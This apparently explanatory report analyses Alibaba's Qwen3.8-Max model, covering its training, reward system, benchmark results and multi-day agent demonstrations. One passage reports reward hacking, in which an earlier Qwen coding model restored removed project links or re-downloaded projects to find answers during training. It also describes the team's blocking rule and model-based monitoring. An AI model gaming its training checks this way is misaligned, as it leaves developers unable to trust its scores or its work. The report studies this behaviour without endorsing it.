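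On BabyVision, Max leads Fable 5 by almost 40 points when the models can't run code, but by less than one point when they can use it, for instance to crop or enlarge part of an image. Max's stronger visual perception may therefore matter less in an agent that has such tools.

In Vision Arena, a comparison run outside Alibaba, people see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. At launch, Max was second with a rating of 1,301, behind Fable 5 with 1,315. On the usual Elo scale, that 14-point gap means Fable 5 would win about 52% of their direct comparisons.

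## What is known about how it was trained?

Alibaba has published a few paragraphs on the reinforcement learning behind Qwen3.8-Max and almost nothing on its pre-training. It has not disclosed the training data, the number of tokens, the knowledge cutoff (the date the data ends), the computing power, the hardware or the optimiser (the method used to update the model's weights, such as Muon). Qwen's model card confirms that the model had both pre-training and post-training and describes its multi-token prediction module as "trained with multiple steps", but gives no other details.

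Nothing published since August seems to have filled these gaps. NVIDIA's *Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B-NVFP4* (2026), the model card for a compressed version of the downloadable model, lists the type, collection and labelling of the training data as "Undisclosed".

The closest information comes from related models. Alibaba Cloud's launch post, *Qwen3.5*, covers the model whose architecture Max reuses. The Qwen team's *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes in far more detail the training of a much smaller, 80-billion-parameter coding model.

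| Undisclosed for Max | Closest published information |
| --- | --- |
| Training data | Qwen3.5: text in 201 languages and dialects, images and video, with stricter filtering than Qwen3 |
| Number of tokens | Qwen3-Max: 36 trillion |
| Knowledge cutoff | Qwen3-Coder-Next: data up to 30 September 2025 |
| Computing power | Flash-Next: about a ninth of what its 397-billion-parameter predecessor needed |
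| Hardware | The Qwen team's software for Gated DeltaNet: speed tests on NVIDIA chips |
| Optimiser | Qwen3.5: AdamW; Flash-Next: mostly Muon |

### How much computing power did pre-training take?

Researchers usually estimate the computation for pre-training with a simple rule:

$$\text{operations} \approx 6 \times \text{active parameters} \times \text{training tokens}$$

The 6 is the sum of two steps. Processing a token takes about two operations per active parameter, the same as when the finished model is in use, and calculating how to adjust the weights takes about four more. With 95 billion active parameters, training therefore takes about 570 billion operations per token. The total depends on the number of training tokens, which only Alibaba knows.

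| Assumed number of tokens | Reason for the assumption | Estimated operations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 15 trillion | Qwen3-Next's count | 0.9 × 10²⁵ |
| 36 trillion | Qwen3-Max's count | 2.1 × 10²⁵ |
| 100 trillion | hypothetical | 5.7 × 10²⁵ |
| 175 trillion | enough to reach 10²⁶ operations | 10 × 10²⁵ |

Alibaba Cloud reported in September 2025 that it trained Qwen3-Max on 36 trillion tokens. That figure only illustrates the possible scale of Qwen3.8-Max's training data, and it may be too low. Alibaba Cloud says it trained Qwen3.5 on far more "visual-text tokens" than Qwen3, whose training data also totaled 36 trillion tokens, but it is unclear whether the total grew or only the share with images.

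Nobody seems to have published an outside estimate of Max's training compute. For comparison, the first model that the research institute Epoch AI estimated was trained with more than 10²⁶ operations was xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025. If Max was trained on 36 trillion tokens, it would have used about a fifth of that amount a year and a half later.

The rule leaves out the computation used to compare tokens in the full-attention layers. Including it adds less than 2% to the total for texts of 4,096 tokens but roughly doubles the total for texts that fill the native window of 262,144 tokens. Developers usually do most of their pre-training on shorter texts, so the correction is probably small.

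A bigger omission is everything outside the main training run, including reinforcement learning and failed experiments. Epoch AI compared three companies, including the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai, and found that final training runs used less than half of their research computing.

Even an exact count of operations wouldn't be enough to identify the hardware. If each chip sustained 400 trillion operations per second, 10,000 chips would need about 59 days for the 36-trillion-token example, and 5,000 would need twice as long. Training time also depends on numerical precision. Alibaba did much of the calculation for Qwen3.5 in 8-bit numbers, which made training over 10% faster and halved the memory for intermediate results. It may have done the same for Max.

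### How Alibaba multiplies training environments

In reinforcement learning for agents, each attempt takes place in an environment, which consists of a task, some files, a set of tools and a way to score the result. Alibaba attributes much of Max's improvement at practical work to increasing the number of environments and the computing power together. It hasn't named the learning algorithm.

The launch post, in Tabbit's translation, describes three features of an environment that Alibaba varies independently:

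- **Task:** a single task, several tasks, or work that lasts for days.
- **Workspace:** a few files, nested folders, or a complicated mixture of folders and file types.
- **Harness:** different kinds of harness, different versions, and different installed skills.

If the subject is unpaid invoices, the task might be to list the overdue ones, to list them and write reminders, or to manage the replies over several days. The workspace might hold three spreadsheets, folders sorted by year, or a jumble of scans and emails. Combining these three tasks and three workspaces with three harnesses (QwenWork, Claude Code and OpenClaw) makes 27 environments, and a fourth harness would add nine more. With 40 tasks, 20 workspaces and five harnesses, 65 parts would make 4,000 environments.

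This takes much less work than building each environment by hand, but the resulting environments overlap. A model probably learns less from 27 versions of three tasks than from 27 unrelated tasks. Alibaba hasn't explained how it counts environments, so a high count doesn't necessarily mean the tasks are varied.

Alibaba also hasn't disclosed where the tasks come from. For Qwen3-Coder-Next, the team produced about 800,000 coding tasks, mostly by machine. One method starts with a real bug fix on GitHub. An agent rebuilds the project as it was before the fix and writes a check that must fail on that version and pass on the fixed one. Another method inserts bugs into working software and keeps only the bugs that make existing tests fail and that disappear when the change is undone. Office work rarely comes with tests like these, so Alibaba needed other ways to score it.

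### Why train in several harnesses?

The best public evidence for mixing harnesses comes from Qwen3-Coder-Next. The team trained models on recordings of agents at work and found that more recordings from one harness steadily improved results in that harness, but the improvement carried over poorly to others. For example, training on recordings from the OpenHands harness helped little in SWE-agent, although the reverse worked moderately well.

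One reason is that harnesses use different formats for tool calls, such as JSON or XML tags. When the team trained with more formats but the same amount of data, the score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bug fixes, went up.

The team also tested whether models could write correct tool calls for five coding harnesses. Qwen3-Coder-Next averaged 92.7% correct, slightly behind DeepSeek-V3.2 at 93.7%. GPT-5.2 averaged 49.3%, with scores from 14% to 84% depending on the harness. This was the team's own test, and it measured formatting rather than whether the model finished the job. Still, it shows that a capable model can fail in an unfamiliar harness just because it formats tool calls incorrectly.

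### One reward system for different kinds of work

For Max, Alibaba combined three kinds of checks in one reward system. For a sales report, for example, the system could run code to check the totals, grade the text and rendered pages against written criteria, and have an agent open the files and try the links.

The team did something similar when it selected web-design examples for Qwen3-Coder-Next. A vision model graded screenshots against a checklist. Software then clicked buttons and filled in forms, and the vision model compared the page before and after. This catches a page that looks finished but has a "Buy" button that does nothing.

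Alibaba says a single system gives more consistent rewards than separate checks for every task. It doesn't say how the system weighs a failed calculation against a well-designed page, which models grade the work, or how often their grades match those of human experts. If the graders give higher scores to long, polished reports, the model will learn to write them whether or not they are useful.

The approach also differs from Qwen3.7-Max's. Alibaba Cloud described that model's environments as combinations of task, harness and verifier, the part that checks the result. The same task could appear with several verifiers, so a trick that passed one might fail another. The description of Qwen3.8-Max lists workspace instead of verifier as the third feature. A weakness in the shared reward system could therefore affect many environments at once, although the system still uses several kinds of checks.

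Earlier Qwen models learned to cheat in training, which researchers call reward hacking. Coding tasks taken from GitHub have their solutions online, so the team removed the links to the original projects. As Qwen3-Coder-Next improved, it learned to restore the links or download the project again and find the answer. The team then blocked any tool call that contained both a project link and a network command. After inspecting recordings by hand, the team concluded that this had effectively ended the cheating. With the block, the average attempt grew from 50 to 130 steps as the model learned to do longer work.

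For Qwen3.7-Max, the team had the model itself monitor reinforcement learning for reward hacking. Over more than 80 hours, it added 13 detection rules and flagged 1,618 cases. Alibaba calls the flags accurate but gives no rate of false alarms or missed cases. It doesn't mention monitoring in its account of Qwen3.8-Max's reward system, though the team presumably still does some. The team was clearly still concerned about reward hacking, because it disabled several download commands when it tested Qwen3.8-Max on NL2Repo-Bench, a coding benchmark.

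### How the data balancer reduces noise

Training software averages the updates from many attempts before it changes the weights. If it picks tasks at random, some batches will contain too many of one kind. When ten tasks are drawn from equal numbers of easy and hard ones, at least seven will be of the same kind about a third of the time.

Suppose coding tasks would raise a certain weight by 3 units on average, and office tasks would raise it by 1. With equal numbers of both, the right update is an increase of 2. A batch with 60 coding tasks and 40 office tasks would give about 2.2, and the opposite mix would give about 1.8, so the size of the update would vary between batches just because the mix changed.

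Alibaba's balancer rebuilds each batch to even out the mix of tasks, difficulty levels, workspaces and harnesses. Statisticians call this stratified sampling. For a batch of *B* independent attempts, the variance of the average update is

$$\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{within}} + \sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{B} \;\text{ with random batches}, \qquad \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{within}}}{B} \;\text{ with balanced ones}$$

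The first variance measures how much updates differ among tasks of the same kind, and the second measures how much the average updates differ between kinds. In the example, the second is 1. If the first is also 1, balancing halves the total variance, so a random batch would have to be twice as large to give equally steady updates. The benefit is smaller when tasks of the same kind vary a lot.

Balancing can also change what the model learns. For example, if 5% of the available tasks last for days and the balancer raises their share to 20%, those tasks get four times as much influence on training. That may be desirable for a model built for long tasks. Alibaba hasn't published the proportions.

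The balancer suggests that Max learned many kinds of work in the same training run. For Qwen3-Coder-Next, the team instead trained separate specialists in web development, tool use, single-answer coding and software engineering, then trained one model to imitate them all. Alibaba hasn't ruled out a similar step for Max.

### Training on tasks that take days

Some attempts at long tasks finish in minutes, while others take days. If all the chips waited for the slowest attempt, most would be idle most of the time.

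For Qwen3.5, Alibaba built a system in which some chips generate attempts while others update the weights. The attempts may then come from a slightly outdated version of the model, so the system limits how old they can be. It also uses router replay, which makes the training software use the same experts the model used during the attempt. Without this, small rounding differences could make the router choose different experts, so the update would apply to the wrong parameters.

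Alibaba reports that these and other changes made reinforcement learning three to five times as fast. It designed the system for Qwen3.5 models of all sizes, so Qwen3.8-Max probably used a later version of it.

### What the training curve shows

Alibaba's main evidence that the approach worked is a chart of Max's average benchmark score during reinforcement learning. According to The Decoder, the score rose from 0.474 to 0.725, peaked at around 4,000 environments and then dipped slightly. In the chart's caption, Alibaba describes the gains as "steady" and "consistent".

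The rise is large, but the chart can't show what caused it. The number of environments and the amount of computation increased together, so more training on the first few hundred environments might have produced much of the same improvement. Separating the two effects would require training one model on few environments and another on many, with equal computation, and Alibaba hasn't published such a comparison.

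The average also does not show which skills improved. Alibaba's caption refers to dozens of public and in-house benchmarks, while The Decoder counts more than ten, and no published list gives a score for each. The slight dip at the end of the curve could be noise, or additional environments may have stopped helping. It is also unclear whether the released model comes from the peak or the end of the curve.

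Alibaba made a stronger claim for Qwen3.7-Max, saying that all the benchmarks in that model's scaling chart used environments absent from training, and that the gains on any subset of them predicted the gains on the rest. This would be good evidence of general improvement, but Alibaba published no supporting data and didn't repeat the claim when it described Qwen3.8-Max's reinforcement learning.

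### Does it work equally well in every harness?

A second chart shows similar results for Max in QwenWork, Claude Code, Codex, OpenClaw and Hermes. If the chart is accurate, users can keep their current harness, and the model doesn't depend on features of Alibaba's own software.

However, the chart doesn't show how well Max would do in a harness it wasn't trained in. *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* reports that Alibaba trained the model in QwenWork and other harnesses, which may include the others in the chart. Given the poor transfer in the Qwen3-Coder-Next experiments, a test with a harness kept out of training would be much more informative. Harnesses with similar averages can also differ on individual tasks, or in the time and tokens they need.

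Results elsewhere suggest that the setup still matters. The Qwen team ran the coding benchmark DeepSWE in two harnesses, and Max did better in Claude Code than in the simpler one. On Terminal Bench 2.1, which tests work on a command line, the team reports 86.6 with Claude Code, while NVIDIA measured 76.0 for the uncompressed downloadable model. NVIDIA doesn't name its harness, and the two tests may also have differed in time limits and other settings, so the harness may explain only part of the gap.

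### Was the training stable?

Large training runs sometimes have loss spikes, sudden jumps in prediction error that can force developers to return to an earlier copy of the model. The optimiser affects how often these spikes occur.

AdamW, the older standard, scales each parameter's update separately, according to the size of its recent updates, while Muon works on a whole matrix of weights at once. Muon breaks the matrix's update into independent directions and gives them all about the same strength, so that no single direction dominates. For example, strengths of 10, 1 and 0.1 in three directions would each become about 1.

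*On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* compares the two on a 25-billion-parameter model with the Qwen3.5 architecture. The Qwen team set the learning rate, which controls the size of each update, too high because this can reproduce in a small model problems that normally appear only in very large ones. The table shows the number of loss spikes per 10,000 training steps. The gated residual in the last column is Flash-Next's system of four parallel lists per token, which Max lacks.

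| Learning rate | Qwen3.5 architecture, AdamW | Qwen3.5 architecture, Muon | Muon and gated residual |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Twice the best value | 4.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Four times the best value | 183 | not reported | 0 |

The older architecture was also less stable at a normal learning rate. The team used Muon to train it and two versions with the gated residual at Flash-Next's scale. Over the first 276 billion tokens, only the older architecture produced updates large enough to trigger clipping, a safeguard that shrinks them.

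These results apply to Max only indirectly. Max has the Qwen3.5 architecture, so it probably had a smaller safety margin than Flash-Next. But nobody outside Alibaba knows whether the team trained Max with AdamW or Muon, and the worst results come from learning rates that no developer would choose for a real run. The team also notes that it had already scaled up the older architecture successfully with AdamW.

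Qwen3-Max is also an encouraging precedent. It has over a trillion parameters, and Alibaba Cloud says its pre-training had no loss spikes. But it used the earlier Qwen3 design, and Qwen3.8-Max has more than two trillion parameters. Alibaba hasn't published the loss curve for Qwen3.8-Max, so its training could have been similarly smooth or needed several restarts.

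## Can it work alone for days?

Alibaba's case that Qwen3.8-Max can work unattended for days rests on demonstrations. Its benchmarks cover shorter work, and the longest time limit in Qwen's model card is 12 hours per run, for PaperBench, which asks a model to reproduce research papers. The launch post, in Tabbit's translation, describes five larger projects:

| Task | Length | Feedback during the run | Reported result |
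| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Build the program oh-my-cli from scratch | about 16 days | automatic tests, user requests | 265 commits, 127 pull requests |
| Reproduce a research paper, then improve on it | about 125 hours | benchmark scores after each training run | 2.7 points above the paper's method |
| Enter the WWW2025 contest | 24 hours | accuracy of each submission | accuracy up from 0.60 to 0.853 |
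| Design a small cryptographic circuit | about 500 interactions | simulation and gate count | 8,298 gates cut to 678 |
| Run online shops | 365 simulated days | sales, prices and bank balance | ¥100,000 turned into ¥416,252 |

All five tasks have an automatic measure of progress, so they are weaker evidence of how well the model would do on work such as a market study, which only a knowledgeable reader can judge.

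### What keeps a long run going

A model keeps nothing between calls, so the harness has to resend the text of the task each time. That text soon outgrows the context window. If each of the roughly 1,100 operations in the paper reproduction added 2,000 tokens, the full record would be 2.2 million tokens, more than twice the extended window. The harness therefore has to store the state of the task outside the window, restart the model with the relevant part, and give it the test results.

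Catching mistakes matters even more than storage. If each of 500 steps had a 1% chance of ruining the project, the model would finish less than 1% of the time. Even with a 0.1% chance per step, it would fail about 40% of the time. Tests improve these odds by letting the model repair many mistakes that would otherwise ruin the project.

The oh-my-cli project shows how such a loop works. The program is itself an agent harness, and Alibaba asked the model to build it from an empty folder and keep improving it. Each improvement went through the same steps:

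1. A request became an issue, an entry in the project's task list on GitHub. Requests came from users, from practices in other projects and from the model's own tests.
2. A dispatcher gave the issue to an agent, and its status changed from "ready" to "leased" to "active".
3. The agent wrote the code and opened a pull request, a proposal to add its changes to the project.
4. Automatic checks built the program, tested its parts separately, and then tested the whole program from end to end.
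5. If the checks passed, the loop merged the changes. If they failed, the issue or pull request went back for repair.

The loop also had a monitor and a watchdog. Alibaba doesn't explain them, but a watchdog is usually a small program that restarts another one when it stops responding. A lease is usually a temporary claim on a task. If an agent crashed halfway through adding a feature, its lease would run out and another agent could pick up the issue and continue from the saved files. The /resume feature, which the model added to oh-my-cli, presumably lets users continue an interrupted session in a similar way.

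By 30 July, after about 16 days, the project had 151 issues, 127 pull requests and 265 commits (saved sets of changes), or about 17 commits a day. The run therefore began around 14 July, five days before Alibaba previewed the model, so an earlier version than the one released in August probably did at least some of the work. The post also calls the project "ten-day-scale", without explaining why this differs from the 16 days.

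These figures measure activity. A commit may add a major feature or correct a typo from the previous commit, and the post gives no count of reversed changes or abandoned issues. The model presumably wrote the tests too, which makes them a weaker safeguard. If it misunderstood a request, it could write the wrong feature and a test that the feature passes.

The description "fully autonomous" also needs some qualification. According to The Decoder, the model turned user requests into issues and assigned them to itself, so users had some influence on what it built. Alibaba doesn't say whether staff filtered the requests or had to restart anything.

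The repository is public, and Alibaba says it holds the project's complete trace. Outsiders could therefore check who made each change, how often later changes undid earlier ones, and whether the program is useful. Nobody seems to have published such a check, and press reports mostly repeat Alibaba's figures.

### Reasoning effort and retained reasoning

Two of the model's settings matter for work like this. The first, reasoning effort, controls how much the model reasons before it acts, and defaults to xhigh, the highest level. A harness could choose low for renaming a file and xhigh for finding the cause of a crash. Over thousands of steps, the difference in time and cost would be large. Alibaba doesn't state which level it used in the demonstrations.

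More reasoning doesn't always help on long tasks. *E-Commerce Bench* (Fan, Shen and colleagues, 2026), a paper written mostly by Alibaba staff, tested another Chinese model, GLM 5.2, at two effort levels in the trading simulation. The model ended the year with an average of ¥301,000 at the "high" level but only ¥115,000 at "max", where it also spent ten times as large a share of its purchasing money on fraudulent suppliers. With five runs per level, chance is unlikely to explain the whole gap in earnings. There is no such comparison for Qwen3.8-Max.

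The second setting, preserve_thinking, keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation and is on by default. Suppose an agent considers replacing a database library at step 12 but decides against it because the new one can't handle old files. That reason stays in the history for later steps. With the setting off, the history would show only the agent's tool calls and answers, and at step 40 the agent might have the same idea again and act on it.

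At 2,000 tokens per step, retained reasoning from a hundred steps would fill about three quarters of the native context window. But keeping it helps with caching, because the earlier text stays unchanged. If the harness removed a passage of reasoning, the server would have to recompute everything after it.

A long run eventually has to drop some of its history. The harness in the trading simulation gives every model a budget of 128,000 tokens. When the history reaches 120,000, the harness deletes the oldest exchanges until it has freed about 60,000, but it always keeps the original instructions and the two latest exchanges. The model can also save up to 20 notes outside the conversation. The harness specifies exactly when deletion will happen, so the model can write down a supplier's best price before the record is deleted. The simulated year therefore tests whether a model can manage with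 a window much smaller than a million tokens, and doesn't test the million-token window itself.

### Reproducing a paper and improving on it

For the second demonstration, the Qwen team gave the model a research paper and a set of GPUs, but no code. The paper, *Unified Data Selection for LLM Reasoning* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026), is about which worked solutions are most useful for training a model to reason.

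Its answer uses entropy, a measure of how unsure a model is about the next token:

$$H_t = -\sum_i P_t(i)\,\ln P_t(i)$$

Here *P* is the probability the model gives to each possible token *i* at position *t*. The entropy is 0 if the model is certain of the next token and 0.69 if it is split evenly between two. Li and colleagues add up the entropies of the 0.5% of tokens with the highest entropy in each solution (50 tokens in a solution of 10,000). They keep the solutions with the highest sums, because a high sum means that the model had several plausible next tokens at many points.

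They tested this by training an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on different selections. The scores below are for AIME24, a set of 30 competition problems, averaged over 16 attempts per problem.

| Training data | AIME24 score |
| --- | --- |
| All solutions | 50.8 |
| 20% with the highest entropy sums | 50.0 |
| 20% with the longest solutions | 46.7 |
| 20% chosen at random | 39.8 |
| 20% with the lowest entropy sums | 18.5 |

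Qwen3.8-Max took about 37 hours to write the data processing, training and evaluation code and reproduce what Alibaba calls the paper's six main conclusions. In its reproduction, the paper's method beat random selection on AIME24 by 7.7 points, compared with 10.2 in the original. A somewhat different gap is normal when someone rebuilds an experiment from a written description.

This is the more convincing half of the demonstration, because a pipeline of several thousand lines either trains a model or fails, and it would be hard to get one working by luck. But Alibaba chose a convenient paper, since five of the nine authors work at Alibaba and the main experiments use a Qwen model.

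The model spent the other 88 hours looking for a better method. It tested 18 ideas in four rounds, using the results of each round to choose the next ideas, and found a method that raised the AIME24 score by another 2.7 points. It ran 33 rounds of GPU training over the whole project.

Each question on a 30-question test is worth 3.3 points, so a score that rose by 2.7 points must be an average over repeated attempts. Both reported gains are consistent with 16 attempts per question, the number used in the paper, and would then equal 13 and 37 more correct answers out of 480. The scores would still be noisy. If each answer were an independent coin flip, the difference between two equally good methods would have a standard error of about 3.2 points. The true figure is lower, because a model gets some questions right or wrong almost every time.

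Repeated attempts also can't remove the randomness of training. In *Not All Tokens Learn Alike* (2026), AIME scores for most methods had a spread of about one point when the same training ran from different random seeds. *Capacity-Dependent Effects of Data Selection for Reasoning* (2026) reports an AIME24 score that rose from 2.5 to 5.4 between neighbouring checkpoints of one training run. Those models solved only a few of the problems, and scores near 50% usually fluctuate more.

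Picking the best of 18 ideas makes the problem worse. Suppose none of the ideas had any effect and chance alone made each measured score vary with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. The best of the 18 would then look about 2.7 points better on average, which is the gain Alibaba reports. The new method may still be a real improvement, but we can't tell from the published number.

If each idea needed its own training run, only 15 of the 33 runs were left for the six conclusions and everything else, so there was little room for repeats. A fair test would train several times with each method, old and new, and compare the results on problems not used in the search. Li and colleagues used six other sets of mathematics problems that could serve this purpose.

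A finance example from the launch post has the same problem on a larger scale. The model directed about 330 sub-agents, which ran about 6,000 backtests (simulated trades on past data) to find signals that predict share prices. The selected signals had excess Sharpe ratios, a measure of return relative to risk, of 0.64 to 1.48. Among 6,000 worthless, unrelated signals tested on five years of data, the best would be expected to reach about 1.7 by luck. The post doesn't state how many years the data covered or whether the selected signals also worked on data kept out of the search.

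### The WWW2025 contest

The contest task was to work out what online shoppers want, using either a customer service conversation or a screenshot. According to Qwen's replay of the run, the organisers were the WWW 2025 conference, Alibaba's Taobao and Tmall Group, and Alibaba Cloud's contest platform, Tianchi.

Qwen3.8-Max trained smaller models to answer the questions instead of answering them itself. It used several Chinese language models for the conversations and Qwen2.5-VL-7B for the screenshots, with another image model helping when the main one was unsure. The system combined their answers by weighted voting, and Qwen3.8-Max adjusted the weights after each submission. It made 45 submissions in 24 hours.

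Accuracy rose from 60% to 85.3%, but 60% is a low starting point. The contest's public starter code, in *WWW2025 Multimodal Intent Recognition for Dialogue Systems Challenge*, reaches 80.6% by fine-tuning a single older Qwen model. If the two figures are comparable, Max's system scored 4.7 points higher and made about a quarter fewer errors.

The final score beat 458 of 526 human teams, or 87%, which is a good result for one day's work. The other 68 teams did as well or better, so the model would have finished around 69th. Alibaba claims in its press release that the model "outperformed human participants", which is true of most participants but leaves out those 68 teams.

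Unlike the AIME24 gain, the score itself is probably reliable. Each of the contest's two rounds had 10,000 test samples. At that size, an accuracy of 85% has a standard error of only about 0.4 points, so even with 45 submissions, luck could have raised the score only a little. Alibaba doesn't say which round's data it used.

The contest rules limited entries to models with fewer than 10 billion parameters and to three model calls per sample. Three language models voting on each conversation would use up all three calls, and the post doesn't state whether the entry kept to the limits. The contest had also ended long before Qwen3.8-Max took part, and at least one leading team has described its solution in a paper, which the model could have seen in training.

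### Shrinking a circuit

In the fourth demonstration, the model designed a circuit for two calculations used in cryptography, the greatest common divisor and the modular arithmetic behind RSA encryption. The circuit had to give correct results with as few logic gates as possible. The model started with a task description, an empty outline of the circuit and a script that checked its designs, but no reference design. It worked through about 500 interactions and 71 evaluations.

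| Stage | Interactions | Gates at the end |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First working design | – | 8,298 |
| Replace the divider | 22 | 2,010 |
| Remove redundant steps and narrow a register | 35–48 | 1,304 |
| Remove registers and reuse a subtractor | 60–113 | 907 |
| Merge separate modules | 170–252 | 765 |
| Refine individual gates | 443–500 | 678 |

The model achieved more than 80% of the reduction by replacing a large block of hardware for finding remainders with a method that repeatedly shifts and subtracts. To find the remainder of 45 divided by 7, for example, the circuit subtracts 28 (four sevens), which leaves 17, and then 14 (two sevens), which leaves 3. It can use the same subtractor each time.

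This is a textbook technique, and the model was correcting its own wasteful first attempt. The later stages are better evidence of persistence. Between interactions 22 and 500, the model cut the remaining circuit by another two thirds, sometimes by reorganising the whole design. Many agents get stuck on small adjustments at that point.

The model also ran the design through software that lays out a physical chip. The chip's area shrank by 81%, and the final version met its timing target at a clock speed of 500 MHz. But a circuit that reuses one subtractor usually needs more clock cycles per calculation, so the smaller circuit could take longer to produce a result than the original. The post doesn't give the number of cycles.

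Two other gaps make the achievement hard to judge. Alibaba calls 678 gates the best result among the participating models, but doesn't name the others or give a figure for a human engineer. The checks also used random inputs, which can cover only a tiny fraction of the possible combinations. If the 16-bit version takes three numbers, there are about 280 trillion. One of the model's shortcuts was to remove a processing step that the rest of the circuit made unnecessary, and a formal proof would be better evidence that such shortcuts are always safe. Real RSA keys are also far longer than 16 bits, typically 2,048 bits or more.

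### A simulated year of online trading

E-Commerce Bench is the best documented of the five, because Fan and colleagues published the rules, the code and the results of all runs. An agent starts with ¥100,000 and runs up to four online shops for a simulated year. It chooses from 6,886 products, bargains with 576 suppliers (152 of them fraudulent), sets prices, ships orders and handles returns. The product and supplier data come from Alibaba's shopping sites.

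Every action except moving to the next day uses up part of a simulated ten-hour working day. Checking a balance takes 10 minutes, and sending a message to suppliers takes 30. Fixed rules determine what customers buy and which prices suppliers accept. A language model only puts the suppliers' decisions into words, so a persuasive message can't get a supplier to accept an absurd price, which was a risk in earlier simulations.

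The launch post says Qwen3.8-Max "wins" with ¥416,252, 38% ahead of second-placed GLM 5.2. The paper reports the same amount as Qwen3.8-Max-Preview's average over five runs, but ranks it fifth of 18 models and first among those with open weights.

| Model | Average final assets | Standard deviation | Share spent on fraudulent suppliers | Repeat-price ratio | Bankrupt runs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
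| GPT-5.6 Sol | ¥1,431,000 | ¥314,000 | 18.5% | 1.22 | 0 of 5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | ¥805,000 | ¥188,000 | 3.5% | 1.57 | 0 of 5 |
| GPT-5.5 | ¥702,000 | ¥616,000 | 16.6% | 1.04 | 2 of 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | ¥498,000 | ¥231,000 | 5.4% | 1.31 | 0 of 5 |
| Qwen3.8-Max-Preview | ¥416,000 | ¥111,000 | 6.1% | 0.83 | 0 of 5 |
| GLM 5.2 (high) | ¥301,000 | ¥124,000 | 2.0% | 1.43 | 0 of 5 |
| Kimi K3 | ¥265,000 | ¥110,000 | 5.9% | 1.51 | 0 of 5 |
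| Qwen3.7-Max | ¥165,000 | ¥134,000 | 9.9% | 1.43 | 0 of 5 |

GPT-5.6 Sol earned more than three times as much as Qwen3.8-Max. That gap and Qwen3.8-Max's improvement over Qwen3.7-Max are both far too large to be chance. Qwen3.8-Max's lead over GLM 5.2 is less certain, at about one and a half standard errors, and five runs are also too few to tell whether it or Claude Opus 4.8 earns more.

Alibaba's claim that the model learned from experience during the year is better supported. The repeat-price ratio measures how much an agent overpays, compared with the best price it has already had, when it buys the same item again from the same honest supplier. A value of 1 is what the same prices would give in random order. An agent that pays ¥10, then ¥9, then ¥8 is improving, while one that pays the same prices in reverse overpays on both repeat orders. Qwen3.8-Max-Preview had the lowest ratio of all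 18 models, and Gemini 3.5 Flash was the only other one below 1.

GPT-5.6 Sol made the most money, even though it overpaid on repeat orders and lost far more to fraud. It made about 3,700 tool calls per run, compared with 1,800 for the Qwen model. Every model, including Qwen's, made at least five of the ten kinds of mistake that Fan and colleagues looked for, such as repeating its own research.

A simulated year also takes much less time than a real one. The Qwen model finished it in 962 turns on average, and the harness moved the clock forward whenever a working day ended. The result is good evidence that the model can stay consistent over nearly a thousand turns, but it doesn't show whether a harness can keep the model running for months.

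### Independent evidence

Apart from the trading simulation, Alibaba reports one successful result per task and no failure rate, so the results don't show how reliably the model completes these tasks. If a model completed a project only 20% of the time, a company that tried ten times would still have an 89% chance of at least one success to report, but a customer who tried once would probably see it fail.

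Outside tests of Qwen3.8-Max cover much shorter work than the demonstrations, which took hundreds or thousands of steps. Even for GDPval-AA, The Decoder reported only 64 steps per task.

*MerchantBench* (2026), another simulation of a year in online retail, includes a human baseline, which the E-Commerce Bench ranking lacks. Across 48 runs with eight language models, the agents fell well short of that baseline. The study came out in July, before the release of Qwen3.8-Max, so it is mainly a warning that a model can beat others at running a simulated shop without running it well.

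The most useful missing number is Qwen3.8-Max's time horizon. METR, which tests how well AI models work autonomously, defines a model's time horizon as how long a skilled person needs for the software tasks that the model completes half the time. METR doesn't seem to have published a figure for Qwen3.8-Max, and its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that limited capacity forces it to skip some releases. It tested several Qwen and DeepSeek models in 2025 and found that DeepSeek's mid-2025 models were about as capable of autonomous work as the leading models of late 2024.

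The running times in Alibaba's demonstrations can't substitute for that number. In the 125-hour paper project, the model averaged about one operation every seven minutes, and it must have spent much of the time waiting for GPUs to finish training. Alibaba estimates that an experienced engineer would need several days just to write the code, but nobody timed an engineer doing it.

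## How well does it do in tests, and at what cost?

At launch, Qwen3.8-Max came close to the best models in both Alibaba's tests and independent ones. Its biggest gains over Qwen3.7-Max were in agent tasks. It uses many more steps and tokens on these, so it costs more to run than you would expect from its token prices.

### Alibaba's own results

Qwen's model card compares the model with four others on 31 text, coding and agent benchmarks. Qwen3.8-Max beats Qwen3.7-Max on all 31. It beats GPT-5.6 Sol on 13 of the 28 that have a score for both, and Claude Fable 5 on only 7 of 26. Six of the results show where it is strong and weak:

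| Benchmark | What it tests | Qwen3.8-Max | Qwen3.7-Max | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PaperBench | writing code to reproduce research papers | 93.0 | 64.8 | 88.8 | 90.5 |
| Terminal Bench 2.1 | working on a command line | 86.6 | 74.5 | 84.6 | 88.8 |
| SWE-bench Pro | changing real software projects | 67.7 | 60.6 | 80.0 | 64.6 |
| DeepSWE 1.1 | software engineering | 56.6 | 21.6 | 70.0 | 73.0 |
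| IFBench | following precise instructions | 82.8 | 79.1 | 63.5 | 72.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | expert questions in many subjects | 43.6 | 41.4 | 53.3 | 47.2 |

The model improved most on agent tasks, gaining 35 points on DeepSWE and 28 on PaperBench. It gained only 2 points on Humanity's Last Exam, which depends more on knowledge and reasoning, and 0.2 on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. This fits Alibaba's account that post-training concentrated on agent tasks.

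Qwen3.8-Max's most impressive result is its score of 93 on PaperBench, but the Qwen team used the benchmark's Code-Dev mode. In that mode, a judge model grades the code without checking whether it reproduces the original paper's results.

IFBench checks whether an answer follows exact rules, for example about its length or the words it may contain. Max scores higher than both closed models, but Qwen3.7-Max did too, so this strength isn't new.

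### Why the columns are not one experiment

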